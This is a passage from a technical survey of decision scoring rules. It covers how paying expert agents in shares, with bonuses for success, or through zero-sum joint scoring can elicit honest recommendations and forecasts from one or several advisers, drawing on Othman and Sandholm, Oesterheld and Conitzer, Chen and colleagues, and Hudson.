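G increases exactly when success earns the agent more than failure at every forecast, except that the two payments may be equal at a forecast of zero. The Brier reward violates this condition, since an agent who forecasts 0.2 earns 0.36 if the action succeeds and 0.96 if it fails.

Othman and Sandholm described the differentiable payments of this kind by two conditions. Success must pay more than failure, and p s′(p, 1) + (1 − p) s′(p, 0) must be zero, where s′ is the rate at which the payment changes with the forecast. The second condition makes the agent's expected payment level off at the honest forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a third condition is missing, namely that the payment for success must rise with the forecast. Without it, the honest forecast could be the bottom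 of a valley instead of the top of a hill. For example, a payment of 1 + (1 − q)² for success and q² for failure meets the first two conditions at every forecast below 1, but the agent's expected payment is

p + p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

so an honest forecast earns less than any other.

### A bonus for success and a penalty for error

Othman and Sandholm's own example of a payment that works is 1 − (1 − q)² after a success and −q² after a failure. Both cases fit the single formula

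x − (x − q)²,

which is a bonus of 1 for success minus the Brier penalty. An honest agent expects p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. The table compares this payment with the Brier reward for three pairs of actions, with the better action first.

| Agent's beliefs | Expected Brier reward | Expected x − (x − q)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5; 0.25 | 0.7500; 0.8125 | 0.2500; 0.0625 |
| 2/3; 1/4 | 0.7778; 0.8125 | 0.4444; 0.0625 |
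| 0.98; 0.01 | 0.9804; 0.9901 | 0.9604; 0.0001 |

In every row, the Brier reward is higher for the worse action, while the new payment is higher for the better one. Misstating the chosen action's chance still reduces the agent's expected payment by the square of the error. Researchers who train language models use the same formula to reward both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence.

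Since x is either 0 or 1, x² equals x, and the formula simplifies to

2qx − q².

The agent is in effect buying 2q shares in the project for a total price of q², where each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The total price of n shares is therefore n²/4, and the marginal price is n/2 per share. An agent who believes the project has a 0.5 chance of success buys until the marginal price reaches 0.5, which happens at one share. It pays 0.25 in total for that share, which it values at 0.5. The number of shares it buys reveals its belief, and owning them gives it a reason to recommend the action most likely to succeed.

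The payments always lie between −1 and 1, because the principal never has to divide by a small probability. The principal also has no reason to break its promise to follow the advice, as long as a success is worth much more to it than the payment.

Risk aversion is also less harmful than it is under weighted scores. Whatever the agent forecasts, it earns at least as much from a success as from a failure, so it wants the action with the highest chance of success even if it dislikes risk. Its forecast may still differ from what it believes. For example, suppose the agent values a payment of w at √w, and the principal adds 1 to every payment to keep it from going negative. If the agent believes the best action has a 0.6 chance of success, it will recommend that action but forecast only about 0.5.

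### How large the bonus must be

Suppose the principal pays a bonus of b for success instead of 1, so that the payment is bx − (x − q)². An honest agent then expects

G(p) = p² − (1 − b)p.

The slope of G is 2p − (1 − b), which is never negative for p between 0 and 1 exactly when b is at least 1. With a smaller bonus, G falls until p reaches (1 − b)/2 and rises after that. For two actions with chances p₁ and p₂,

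G(p₁) − G(p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − (1 − b)),

so the agent recommends the worse action exactly when the two chances add up to less than 1 − b. With no bonus, this is the condition for the plain Brier reward, that they add up to less than 1.

A bonus just below 1 fails only when both actions are very poor. If b is 0.9, it fails only when the two chances of success add up to less than 0.1, so the principal loses at most ten percentage points. If the agent's beliefs were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it would recommend the worse of two actions 50% of the time with no bonus, 12.5% with a bonus of 0.5, and 0.5% with a bonus of 0.9.

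The threshold follows from the number of shares the agent holds, which is the coefficient of x when the payment is written as (2q − (1 − b))x − q². If b is below 1, the agent starts out owing 1 − b shares, and if it buys fewer than that, it is paid more when the project fails than when it succeeds. If b is above 1, the agent gets b − 1 free shares, which give it a stronger incentive to recommend well without changing the penalty for a bad forecast.

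No finite bonus does the same for the log score. Adding b for success gives

G(p) = bp + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which has slope b + log(p/(1 − p)). The logarithm goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so G always falls at first. Using natural logarithms and a bonus of 5, G falls until p reaches about 0.0067. An agent who believes that one action has a 0.4% chance of success and another a 0.01% chance expects −0.0061 from recommending the first and −0.0005 from recommending the second, so it recommends the second.

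This failure may not matter much in practice. With a bonus of 5, the agent's bad advice can lower the chance of success by at most 1.8 percentage points. If the principal knows that every action has at least a 1% chance of success, a bonus of 4.6 is enough to remove the problem.

### Only expected utility can be strictly elicited

Many projects have more than two possible outcomes. An energy project, for example, might return 0, 5 or 10 million dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow any finite number of outcomes and give each a utility, which measures how much the principal values it. The agent recommends an action and forecasts the probability of every outcome. They prove that a payment rule that never rewards bad recommendations can give the agent a strict reason to report the expected utility honestly, but no other part of the forecast.

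Suppose a wind farm will certainly return 5, while a solar plant is equally likely to return 0 or 10. Both have an expected return of 5, so an honest agent must expect the same payment, V, from recommending either. Suppose it expected more from recommending solar. If solar's chance of returning 10 were very slightly lower, the agent's expected payment would hardly change, so it would still recommend solar even though wind would now be better. Likewise, if it expected more from recommending wind, it would still recommend wind after a slight improvement made solar better. An honest agent must also expect V from recommending any other action with an expected return of 5.

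An agent who believes that the return has a 1/4 chance of being 0, a 1/2 chance of being 5 and a 1/4 chance of being 10 would expect V from reporting that forecast. The forecast is an even mixture of the wind farm's prospects and the solar plant's, so V must be the average of the report's expected payment when the return is certain to be 5 and its expected payment when the return is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Neither expected payment can exceed V, because an agent with either belief would expect V from being honest. Both must therefore equal V, so an agent who is certain of a return of 5 loses nothing by reporting the wider spread.

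The same example shows how the payment must depend on the result. For that report, a return of 5 pays V, and returns of 0 and 10 pay V on average. The payment for 5 is therefore halfway between the payments for 0 and 10. In general, once the agent has reported, its payment must be affine in the principal's utility, which means that it follows a straight line:

payment = n × utility − c.

Here n and c may depend on the report, but n cannot be negative, or the agent would recommend the worst action. A payment that curves upwards, such as one proportional to the square of the return, would encourage the agent to take risks. This payment would average 50 for the solar plant and 25 for the wind farm, so the agent would recommend solar even if wind were somewhat better.

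### Shares on a price schedule

The straight line describes what the agent earns after paying c for n shares in the principal's project, each of which pays $1 per unit of utility. The total price can depend only on the number of shares, because if two reports bought the same number at different prices, the agent would never give the more expensive one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper payment amounts to selling or giving away shares on such a schedule, with a price per share that never falls as the agent buys more. The schedule must be the same for every action, or the agent could favour an action because its shares were cheaper.

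Suppose each share pays $1 per million dollars of return, and the price starts at zero and rises by one cent with each share sold. If the best project has an expected return of $6 million, a share in it is worth $6 to the agent, so the agent buys until the price reaches $6. It gets 600 shares for about $1,800 and expects them to pay $3,600, for a profit of about $1,800. If it instead recommended a project with an expected return of $5 million, it would buy 500 shares for about $1,250 and expect them to pay $2,500, so its expected profit would fall to about $1,250.

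The principal can choose a schedule based on what it wants to know. If the agent gets a fixed number of shares and can't buy more, it has a reason to recommend the best project but no reason to reveal the return it expects. If the principal gives the agent 100 shares and offers 100 more at $6 each, whether the agent buys them shows only whether it expects a return above or below $6 million. If the price rises continuously as the agent buys more, its purchase reveals the exact return it expects. No schedule can let the agent hold a negative number of shares, so a market with several agents could not allow short-selling.

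When the outcome is Bernoulli, the expected value of x is the chance of success, which determines the whole distribution. Othman and Sandholm's payment can therefore elicit everything about the chosen action.

With more outcomes, the principal loses information. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier example, the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Suppose the outcomes have utilities from 1 to 10, and the bad outcome has utility 1. A share in the best action is then worth 5.5 and a share in the bad one is worth 1, so an agent with shares recommends the best action. But a coin toss between 1 and 10 would also have an expected utility of 5.5. A company that might go bankrupt at 1 would like to know whether the chance of that outcome is 10% or 50%, and no proper payment gives the agent a strict reason to report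 that chance truthfully.

The company could deal with this by giving bankruptcy a much lower utility. The agent's recommendation would then take the risk into account, but its forecast of the risk would still be unreliable.

The theorem concerns perfect incentives, but a principal who tolerates a small error in the recommendation can learn more. Suppose the principal gives the agent one share plus a tenth of the Brier score on the full forecast. An honest agent expects 0.01 from the Brier part if it recommends the action with ten equally likely outcomes, and 0.1 if it recommends an action with a certain outcome. It would therefore recommend the certain action even if that action's expected utility were lower, as long as the difference was less than 0.09. The agent also now has a strict, though weak, incentive to report the whole distribution honestly. Reporting a 50% chance each of 1 and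 10 when all ten outcomes are equally likely would reduce its expected payment by 0.04.

### A principal with its own evidence

A principal who has private information can also pay the agent in shares of the result. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principal has seen a piece of evidence that the agent has not. The agent reports how likely each possible piece of evidence is, which action it would recommend in each case, and the expected utility of that action.

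In the earlier example, a company has measured the wind at its site, where good and bad conditions are equally likely. A wind farm has a 0.8 chance of making a profit if conditions are good and a 0.2 chance if they are bad. A solar plant would have a 0.7 chance in either case. The agent should therefore recommend wind if conditions are good and solar if they are bad.

The company sells two kinds of share. One pays if conditions are good and the chosen project makes a profit, and the other if conditions are bad and the chosen project makes a profit. To an agent who recommends correctly, they are worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The company can pay an ordinary proper score for the forecast of the conditions, because the choice of project does not affect them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest payment that makes all these reports strictly honest, apart from those about rejected actions,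 is

kₑ + mₑx − ½(sum of all the squared k's and m's),

where e is the evidence the company actually saw, kₑ is the reported probability of that evidence, and mₑ is the reported value of the corresponding share. In the example, an honest agent expects 0.391. If it recommended wind whatever the conditions, the second share would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the agent would expect 0.335.

The company divides each share's value by the probability of the conditions to get forecasts of 0.8 for wind in good conditions and 0.7 for solar in bad ones. It doesn't have to reveal its measurements before the agent reports, but it must reveal them honestly when it pays. If the agent recommended different projects for good and bad conditions, it can check the company's claim against the project that was built; otherwise, it has to trust the company.

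### Principals who do not maximise an average

Chen and colleagues study a single agent who recommends an action, or a lottery over actions, and forecasts the outcomes that will follow. The principal ranks the possible outcome distributions, and may care about more than expected utility. They call a payment a recommendation rule if it always leads the agent to recommend whatever the agent believes will produce the distribution the principal ranks highest.

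Such a payment exists exactly when there is a convex function G that is higher for one distribution than for another whenever the principal strictly prefers the first. G must also have a tangent at distributions where some outcome has zero probability. The principal can put this G into the tangent formula. The agent's expected payment for an honest forecast is then G of the forecast distribution, so it recommends the action with the highest G. The agent doesn't have to know what the principal prefers, because the payment already reflects those preferences.

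Convexity is necessary, as with ordinary scores, because the most an agent can expect to earn is always a convex function of the true probabilities. If no convex function agrees with the principal's ranking, then in some case the agent will expect to earn at least as much from a less preferred distribution as from a more preferred one.

The condition rules out principals who prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. Suppose an energy company must build its plant in one of two equally deserving towns, and thinks a coin toss would be fairer than choosing either. A convex function can't give the coin toss a higher value than both certain outcomes, so no payment makes an agent recommend it. If a principal meets the condition, some single action is at least as good as any lottery, so the agent never needs to recommend a random choice.

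An expected-utility maximiser always meets the condition, since expected utility is linear in the probabilities and therefore convex. Chen and colleagues also show that if G is strictly convex, the agent has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution for its recommended action. They leave open whether other preferences allow this. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem explains why an expected-utility maximiser gets such a report for a Bernoulli outcome but not when there are three or more outcomes with a range of utilities. Many distributions then have the same expected utility, and the agent must earn the same for all of them, so G is constant across them and not strictly convex.

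All these payments require the principal to put its preferences into numbers before asking for advice. Hudson avoids this by making several agents compete.

If the principal will eventually see the facts that decided which action was best, it can reward a recommendation even without following it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes paying the agent the value that its recommended action would have had. Suppose a mayor values a ceremony in the park at 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a ceremony in a hall at 0.6 whatever the weather. Wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, a forecaster who recommends the park earns 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, and one who recommends the hall earns 0.6. The forecaster therefore recommends the park exactly when it believes the chance of rain is below 0.4.

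### Paying for good prospects

Paying an agent in shares rewards it for the company's good prospects as well as for its own knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that solar has a 0.9 chance of making a profit. An agent who repeats this expects to receive 0.81 under Othman and Sandholm's payment. An agent who discovers that the company's best project has only a 0.3 chance expects to receive 0.09 for reporting it, although the company may learn much more from this report.

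Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no proper payment avoids this. Two pieces of information that imply the same expected utility for the best action must earn the same, however differently they affect the principal's plans. Suppose the company believes solar has a 0.6 chance of making a profit and wind a 0.5 chance. One agent confirms both figures. Another finds that solar has only a 0.2 chance and wind a 0.6 chance, so the company switches to wind and triples its chance of a profit. Both agents expect to earn 0.36.

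The company could charge an entry fee of 0.36, so that an agent with nothing to add would earn nothing on average. But the second agent would then earn nothing either, and an agent who knew that the best project had a 0.3 chance would expect to lose 0.27. If agents know their information before they sign up, those with bad news will stay away. The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for more useful information is to set the size of the reward in advance, according to how much the principal would pay to learn what the agent knows.

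The principal also learns nothing reliable about the alternatives. An agent that recommends solar with a forecast of 2/3 earns the same whether it gives wind a probability of 0.6 or zero. If the company fails to get planning permission for solar, it can't rely on the forecast for wind and has to ask again with solar off the list. The company never tries an action the agent rejects, so it gathers no evidence of its own about whether the agent was right. Weighted scores provide reliable forecasts for the alternatives and, occasionally, evidence from trying them.

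### When information is costly

So far, the agent has had its information from the start, so the shares can be tiny. Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that earlier models would allow the principal to pay a trillionth of its profit. If the agent has to spend money or effort to learn anything, the size of the payment matters, and so does the kind of information it rewards.

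Suppose the agent believes that solar has a 0.7 chance of making a profit and wind a 0.4 chance. It can carry out one of three studies, each with two equally likely findings. A study of solar would put solar's chance at 0.5 or 0.9. A survey of the wind site would put wind's chance at 0.05 or 0.75. A rougher desk study of wind would put it at 0.15 or 0.65. Only the survey can change the choice, because only its good finding puts wind ahead of solar. The table shows how much each study raises the company's chance of a profit and the agent's expected payment, before the cost of the study.

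| Study | Company's chance of profit | Half of the result | x − (x − q)² | Weighted Brier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar study | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Wind survey | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.036 | 0.123 |
| Wind desk study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

An agent who owns a fixed fraction of the result values each study at the same fraction of what it is worth to the company. The agent may skip a useful study because of its cost, but will never pay for a useless one. Othman and Sandholm's payment also rewards the agent for a better forecast of the chosen action, so if all three studies cost the same, the agent would study solar, even though that cannot improve the company's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that a fixed fraction is the only payment that elicits honest recommendations without ever making an agent prefer information irrelevant to the decision over relevant information.

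Weighted scores reward accuracy about every action. In the example, this makes the wind survey the most attractive study, but the desk study also earns the agent 0.063. If the survey cost 0.08 and the desk study 0.01, the agent would choose the desk study. The desk study would be worth its cost to a company that wants reliable forecasts of all its options, but not to one that only wants to choose well.

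A fixed fraction must be large enough to cover the cost of research, which the principal usually doesn't know. Let v be the expected gain from acting on the best available information, before deducting its cost, and let α be the agent's fraction of the result. If the information is free, the principal could have kept all of v but gives away αv. If the information costs slightly more than αv, the agent doesn't acquire it, and the principal misses a net gain of almost (1 − α)v. Raising α increases the first loss and reduces the second, and the two are equal when α is 1/2.

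Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that paying a single agent half the profit limits the shortfall to half of v, whatever information is available and whatever it costs. (They call this shortfall regret, but it compares a single decision with the ideal one and does not accumulate over rounds.) No other payment scheme guarantees as small a shortfall, even if it also asks for forecasts and the principal knows v. If v is $1 million, the principal ends up at most $500,000 worse off than if it knew everything the agent could learn and controlled the research itself. If the agent received only 10% of the profit, it would not do a study costing $150,000, and the shortfall would be $850,000.

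Half the profit is a lot to pay for advice, but the result assumes the principal knows little. If it knows that useful information is cheap, it can offer much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a result by Chassang that lets the principal set the fraction using an upper limit on the ratio of cost to value. If the best information costs at most 1% of its value, the formula gives the strongest guarantee when the agent gets 10%, and the principal then keeps at least 81% of v. The fraction has to be well above 1% because the agent might otherwise settle for something cheaper and much less useful. With a 10% share, an agent that spends $10,000 on information worth $1 million expects to make $90,000. It would make just as much from free information worth $900,000, which would leave the principal with $810,000.

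Paying the agent a fixed fraction of the result also makes it share in losses. If its research shows that every project will probably lose money, the agent may want to withdraw from the contract. It has no such incentive if the principal can always decline every project at no cost. An agent legally protected from paying out of its own pocket cannot hold a share that includes losses.

If the principal will see the relevant facts whichever action it takes, it can instead pay for research using an ordinary proper score. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a portfolio manager who pays an analyst to research a company before deciding whether to buy its shares. The manager can look up the share price later whether or not they buy, so a proper score keeps the analyst honest. The manager still has to choose the score that encourages the right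 amount of research at the lowest cost. The paper shows how a manager who doesn't know the analyst's costs can learn over many rounds which score to offer.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) finds that, for a single uncertain quantity, the best score offers the agent a bet with two sides. Suppose an event has a 1/2 chance, and research would show that its true chance is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the principal pays 1 for picking the right side and nothing otherwise, research raises the agent's expected payment from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the Brier reward, which also never exceeds 1, research raises the expected payment only from 0.75 to 0.91. The bet gives a much stronger incentive to do the research, but it reveals only which side of 1/2 the agent's belief is on.

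The energy company could not use this bet to pay for a recommendation. If the agent could recommend any project and then bet on its failure, the surest way to win would be to recommend one with no chance of success.

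## Several agents: sequential markets and zero-sum scoring

A share in the result gives a sole agent a reason to recommend the best action. With several agents, the same payment can be used in a market scoring rule, which pays each agent the new forecast's score minus the previous one's, but this subtraction removes the reward for success.

### Why the bonus for success cancels

Othman and Sandholm's payment for a sole agent is x − (x − q)², a bonus for success minus the Brier penalty. In a market, an agent who moves the chosen action's forecast from r to q earns

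[x − (x − q)²] − [x − (x − r)²] = (x − r)² − (x − q)².

The bonus appears in both scores, so it cancels whatever its size, leaving the market payment under the plain Brier reward. An honest agent again expects (p − r)² and wants the principal to take the action whose public forecast is most wrong. The agent in the energy market who profited by declaring wind hopeless could profit in the same way here.

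The payment, 2(q − r)x − (q² − r²), is equivalent to the profit from trading shares. An agent who raises a forecast buys shares. An agent who lowers one sells shares it doesn't own (short-selling) and makes money if the project fails, so it wants the principal to go ahead with a project it considers overrated. The principal could forbid agents to lower forecasts, but agents could still steer the choice by raising forecasts too far.

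### Exaggerating the worse action

Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, an agent can gain by exaggerating a worse action's chance of success, whatever proper score the market uses. Suppose the public forecasts are 0.8 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. The last agent agrees about action 1 but believes action 2 has a 0.75 chance of success. If it honestly raises action 2 to 0.75, the principal still takes action 1 and the agent earns nothing. If it raises action 2 to 0.81, the principal takes action 2. The agent then expects to gain 0.15² − 0.06², or about 0.019, and the principal's chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

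Changing the score can't rule out every such case, because under any smooth, strictly proper score, the agent gains by exaggerating once the two actions are close enough. If its belief about action 2 were closer to 0.8, it would need to exaggerate less to put action 2 ahead, so it would lose less by exaggerating. It would also gain more by correcting the 0.6.

Othman and Sandholm therefore designed automated market makers that leave as little room for manipulation as possible. An exponential curve shows how a score can limit exaggeration. If G(p) = e^(kp) in the tangent-line formula, an agent who believes p and reports a higher q expects a score of

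e^(kq) × [1 − k(q − p)].

This is zero or negative once the exaggeration reaches 1/k. If the old forecast was below p, its expected score is positive, so subtracting it leaves the agent with a loss. With k = 20, an agent can gain from exaggerating only if it exaggerates by less than 0.05. If the best action's forecast is already right, exaggeration can reduce the principal's chance of success by at most five percentage points.

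However, under this score an agent loses about 22,000 times as much from a small misstatement at 0.8 as from the same misstatement at 0.3, so agents have almost no reason to correct low forecasts. The limit also fails if agents may lower forecasts. In the example, the agent could lower the forecast for action 1 below 0.75, report its honest 0.75 for action 2, and earn the full 0.0225 under the Brier reward, because action 2 would be chosen and the bets on action 1 would be void.

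### A market that assumes honest bids

*A Simple Decision Market Model*, by Grainger, Sun and colleagues, claims that its market always selects the best action without randomizing. The market is a version of what Othman and Sandholm call a joint elicitation market. There, one contract pays $1 if the company builds solar, and another pays $1 if the company builds solar and makes a profit. If the first costs $0.50 and the second $0.30, the implied chance of a profit if it builds solar is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The company builds the project with the highest ratio.

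Othman and Sandholm pointed out that an agent who knows when the market will close can pick any project, buy contracts that pay $1 each if it is built, and then make it the winner at the last moment.

Grainger and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents are risk-neutral, myopic and not strategic. Every agent must bid in every round and bids what it believes a contract is worth, given its own information and past prices. Myopia in the usual sense does not rule out the last-minute buyer, who profits from a single trade. They therefore need the stronger assumption that agents ignore their influence on the decision, which means they assume the honesty that a payment is supposed to produce.

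Grainger and colleagues prove that when agents bid honestly, prices reflect all their information by the second round if each agent's bid depends on its information and every agent learns another's information from the first price. The second condition is demanding. Suppose three agents each bid $0.70 on good news and $0.40 on bad. An agent with bad news who sees an average bid of $0.50 knows that one of the others had good news, but not which.

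The contracts in this model would also give self-interested agents no reason to forecast profits accurately. The second contract pays when the company chooses the project, without waiting to see whether it makes a profit, which Grainger and colleagues present as an advantage for long projects. The payment is the ratio of the two market prices. If the company has a 0.5 chance of choosing solar, a second contract that costs $0.30 pays $0.60 when the company chooses solar, so it is worth $0.30. If the contract cost $0.10, it would pay $0.20 and be worth $0.10. The contract is always worth its price, so an agent can't make money by correcting a wrong price.

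### Shares for several agents

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the share scheme without using a public forecast. Their agents begin with the same beliefs, and then each privately sees a piece of evidence. Each agent reports its evidence to the principal, along with how likely each combination of the others' evidence is, which action it would recommend in each case, and how much that action would be worth.

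Suppose one agent has measured the wind at the company's site and another knows the price of solar panels. A wind farm has a 0.8 chance of making a profit if the wind is good and 0.2 if it is bad. A solar plant has a 0.9 chance if panels are cheap and 0.5 if they are expensive. If the wind is good, the first agent recommends solar if the second reports cheap panels, and wind otherwise. The company takes the recommendation each agent gave for the evidence the other reported, and follows the majority. To pay each agent, it treats the other agents' reports as its own private evidence and uses the payment rule for a sole agent in that case.

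If conditions are good and panels are expensive, the second agent could falsely report that they are cheap. The company would then build a solar plant with a 0.5 chance of profit instead of a wind farm with a 0.8 chance, and the agent's shares would lose value. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the principal has little choice about how to pay agents. If the others' reports don't rule out any belief an agent might hold about the actions, then any scheme with an equilibrium in which the principal always takes the best action must pay that agent according to one of the share schedules from the single-agent case. The agent can hold any positive number of shares, or none, but it must never be able to short the project. An agent who profits from failure would want the principal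 to choose badly, and might have enough information to make that happen. An agent with bad news can therefore only buy fewer shares, whereas in an ordinary prediction market it could sell and earn as much as an agent with good news.

The principal can pay an agent differently when another agent's report settles the choice. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the first agent sometimes knows for certain which action is best, and the second knows the outcome probabilities for every action. When the first agent names the best action, the principal takes it whatever the second agent says. The second agent then cannot influence the choice, so the principal can safely pay it a Brier score for its forecast.

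To reward useful evidence more, the principal must set the size of the reward in advance, just as it must with a single agent. With several agents, it can base that size on how much an agent's evidence would be worth to someone who already had the others' evidence. An agent who can only repeat what the others know then always earns zero.

### Several agents who pay for information

A principal who knows nothing about the cost of information can limit its worst-case shortfall by giving a sole agent half the profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that with n agents, the best guarantee comes from giving each agent 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so that the principal keeps an equal share. The shortfall can then be as large as n/(n + 1) of v, where v is the expected gain from the best available information before subtracting its cost.

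With two agents, each gets a third of v. As with a sole agent, the worst cases are when the information is free, so the principal gives away two thirds of v, and when it would cost one agent slightly more than its third, so nobody acquires it. No other payment scheme gives as good a guarantee. The guarantee gets worse as the number of agents grows because the principal doesn't know who can find the useful information, so it has to offer all of them enough.

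The principal can do better if it knows that all the agents can obtain the same kinds of information at the same cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse this case under the further assumption that losing one agent's information either makes the rest worthless or makes no difference. The best shares are then unequal, even though the agents are identical:

| Agents | Equal shares | Worst-case shortfall | Unequal shares for similar agents | Worst-case shortfall |
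|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50v | 0.50 | 0.50v |
| 2 | 0.33 each | 0.67v | 0.40; 0.20 | 0.60v |
| 3 | 0.25 each | 0.75v | 0.35; 0.18; 0.12 | 0.65v |

With two agents, the principal gives one a share of 0.4v and the other 0.2v, so it gives away 0.6v if information is almost free. If the project needs one study costing slightly more than 0.4v, neither agent does it, and the principal misses a net gain of almost 0.6v. If the project needs two studies costing slightly more than 0.2v each, the agent with the smaller share refuses, and the principal again misses a net gain of almost 0.6v, because the studies would have cost about 0.4v in total. Only one agent needs a large share, because an expensive study can be worthwhile only if the project needs few of them.

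These guarantees apply to the equilibrium that is best for the principal, and agents may end up in a worse one. Suppose two studies cost $10,000 each and are worth $300,000 together but nothing separately. If two agents each get a third of the profit and do one study each, each makes $90,000. But an agent that expects the other to do nothing would lose $10,000 by doing its own study. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that whenever an equilibrium falls short of the guarantee, all the agents would be better off gathering the information that is best for the principal. That gives them a reason to coordinate, although the better arrangement may not be an equilibrium.

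### Scoring agents against each other

Hudson makes agents compete on accuracy, so that the principal doesn't have to pay them according to its own utility. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The most accurate single forecast is exactly 70%, because the patient then gets no extra care and the forecast is only 20 points too low. Any higher forecast would bring extra care and be more than 50 points too high.

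If one agent forecasts the outcome of each treatment separately, it again has an incentive to steer the hospital's choice. The chance of survival is 0.8 with extra care and 0.1 with ordinary care. A sole agent under the Brier reward would therefore understate the chance of survival with extra care, so that the hospital chooses ordinary care, whose outcome is more predictable.

Under joint scoring, two or more agents simultaneously forecast the outcome of every action. The hospital takes the action that received the most favourable forecast from any agent. Once it sees the outcome, it pays each agent the score of that agent's forecast for the chosen action, minus the average score of the other agents' forecasts for the same action. These payments are zero-sum. The table shows an example with two agents, A and B, who both know the true chances. Each pair gives the survival forecasts for extra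 care and ordinary care, in that order.

| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Hospital's choice | A's expected payment | Who could do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8; 0.1 | 0.8; 0.1 | Extra care | 0 | Neither |
| 0.05; 0.1 | 0.8; 0.1 | Extra care | −0.5625 | A, by reporting 0.8 for extra care |
| 0.05; 0.1 | 0.05; 0.1 | Ordinary care | 0 | Either, by reporting 0.8 for extra care |
| 0.8; 0.9 | 0.8; 0.9 | Ordinary care | 0 | Either, by reporting 0.1 for ordinary care |

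In the second row, agent A gives a pessimistic forecast for extra care to keep it from being chosen, but B's forecast is enough to get it chosen anyway. Even if A had succeeded, it would have gained nothing. Ordinary care is easier to predict, but this would raise both agents' scores by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged.

Both agents tell the same lie in the third row. If one of them switches to an honest 0.8, the hospital gives extra care and the honest agent outscores the other by 0.75², or 0.5625. In the fourth row, both exaggerate the benefits of ordinary care. If one of them reports the truth instead, the other's forecast keeps ordinary care ranked first, and the honest agent gains 0.8², or 0.64.

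This reasoning extends to any number of agents. An honest agent scores at least as well as every other agent on any action, so each agent can guarantee itself an expected payment of at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, every agent's expected payment in equilibrium is zero. No equilibrium can therefore include a lie that would let another agent earn more. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action without randomizing, and all agents forecast its outcomes honestly.

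In a market scoring rule, the principal subtracts the score of an old forecast, which may be more wrong about some actions than others. In zero-sum scoring, the principal subtracts the scores of rival agents who are trying to forecast accurately. The benchmark r in the formula (p − r)² then equals p in equilibrium, so an honest agent expects no gain from correcting it, whichever action is chosen. Hudson also proves that any symmetric payment that achieves this result must be zero-sum.

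### How the principal combines the forecasts

If the principal judges each action by its most favourable forecast, no single agent can veto a good action. But if one agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of success and another forecasts 0.1, the principal may not want to act as if 0.9 were right. In equilibrium, the agents never disagree like this about the chosen action, but the rule works only if they believe the principal would follow it even if they disagreed.

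Averaging the forecasts is easier to accept, but Hudson proves that it works only for two agents, and only if the principal's preferences satisfy a condition that every expected-utility maximiser meets. Suppose action 1 has a 0.9 chance of success and action 2 a 0.6 chance, and three agents all report 0 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. The most one agent can do to get action 1 chosen is to report 1 for it and 0 for action 2. The averages are then 0.33 and 0.4, so the principal still takes action 2, the worse action, and no agent can gain by changing its report.

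With only two agents, the same change would move the averages to 0.5 and 0.3, and the principal would take action 1. With three agents, two of them could get the same result by changing their reports together, each gaining about 0.4 at the third agent's expense. Hudson shows that averaging works for any number of agents if every group of agents can coordinate in this way. Alternatively, the principal can pick one agent at random and take the action that this agent's forecasts favour. In equilibrium the agents agree about which action is best, so the action taken doesn't depend on which agent is picked.

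When there are many actions, the principal can divide them into two halves, ask what would happen if it chose from each half, discard the worse half and repeat until one action is left. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions. Hudson also describes a method that needs only one comparison. An agent first forecasts which action the principal will take, and the agents then compare that action with all the others as a group.

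### Which forecasts are honest

Joint scoring gives agents a strict incentive to be honest only about the action the principal takes. Forecasts for the other actions can be wrong in equilibrium, but only if no rival could profit by getting one of those actions chosen.

Suppose action 1 has a 0.8 chance of success and action 2 a 0.7 chance. If agent A reports t for action 2, agent B could report slightly more than 0.8 and get action 2 chosen. B would then gain (t − 0.7)² from A's error and lose about 0.1² for its own exaggeration, so A is safe only if t is between 0.6 and 0.8. If action 2's true chance were 0.3, B would have to exaggerate by 0.5, and A could safely report anything from 0 to 0.8. The principal can therefore rely more on forecasts for actions that are nearly as good as the best one than on forecasts for much worse actions.

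Hudson also gives a decision rule that makes honesty about every action strictly best. The principal takes an action the agents disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action with the best forecast. Any difference between the forecasts would therefore let an agent gain by correcting an error. But a tiny accidental disagreement can make the principal take a terrible action, so the rule has little practical use.

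The principal can instead randomise over only the actions it would be willing to take. For example, it could take the leading action with probability 0.98, the runner-up with probability 0.02, and the others never. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how the action probabilities respond to the forecasts, the agents then have a strict incentive to report honestly on both actions, and the principal takes each action with the same probability as if it knew the true chances. This rule doesn't have full support, so the principal never has to risk a disastrous action.

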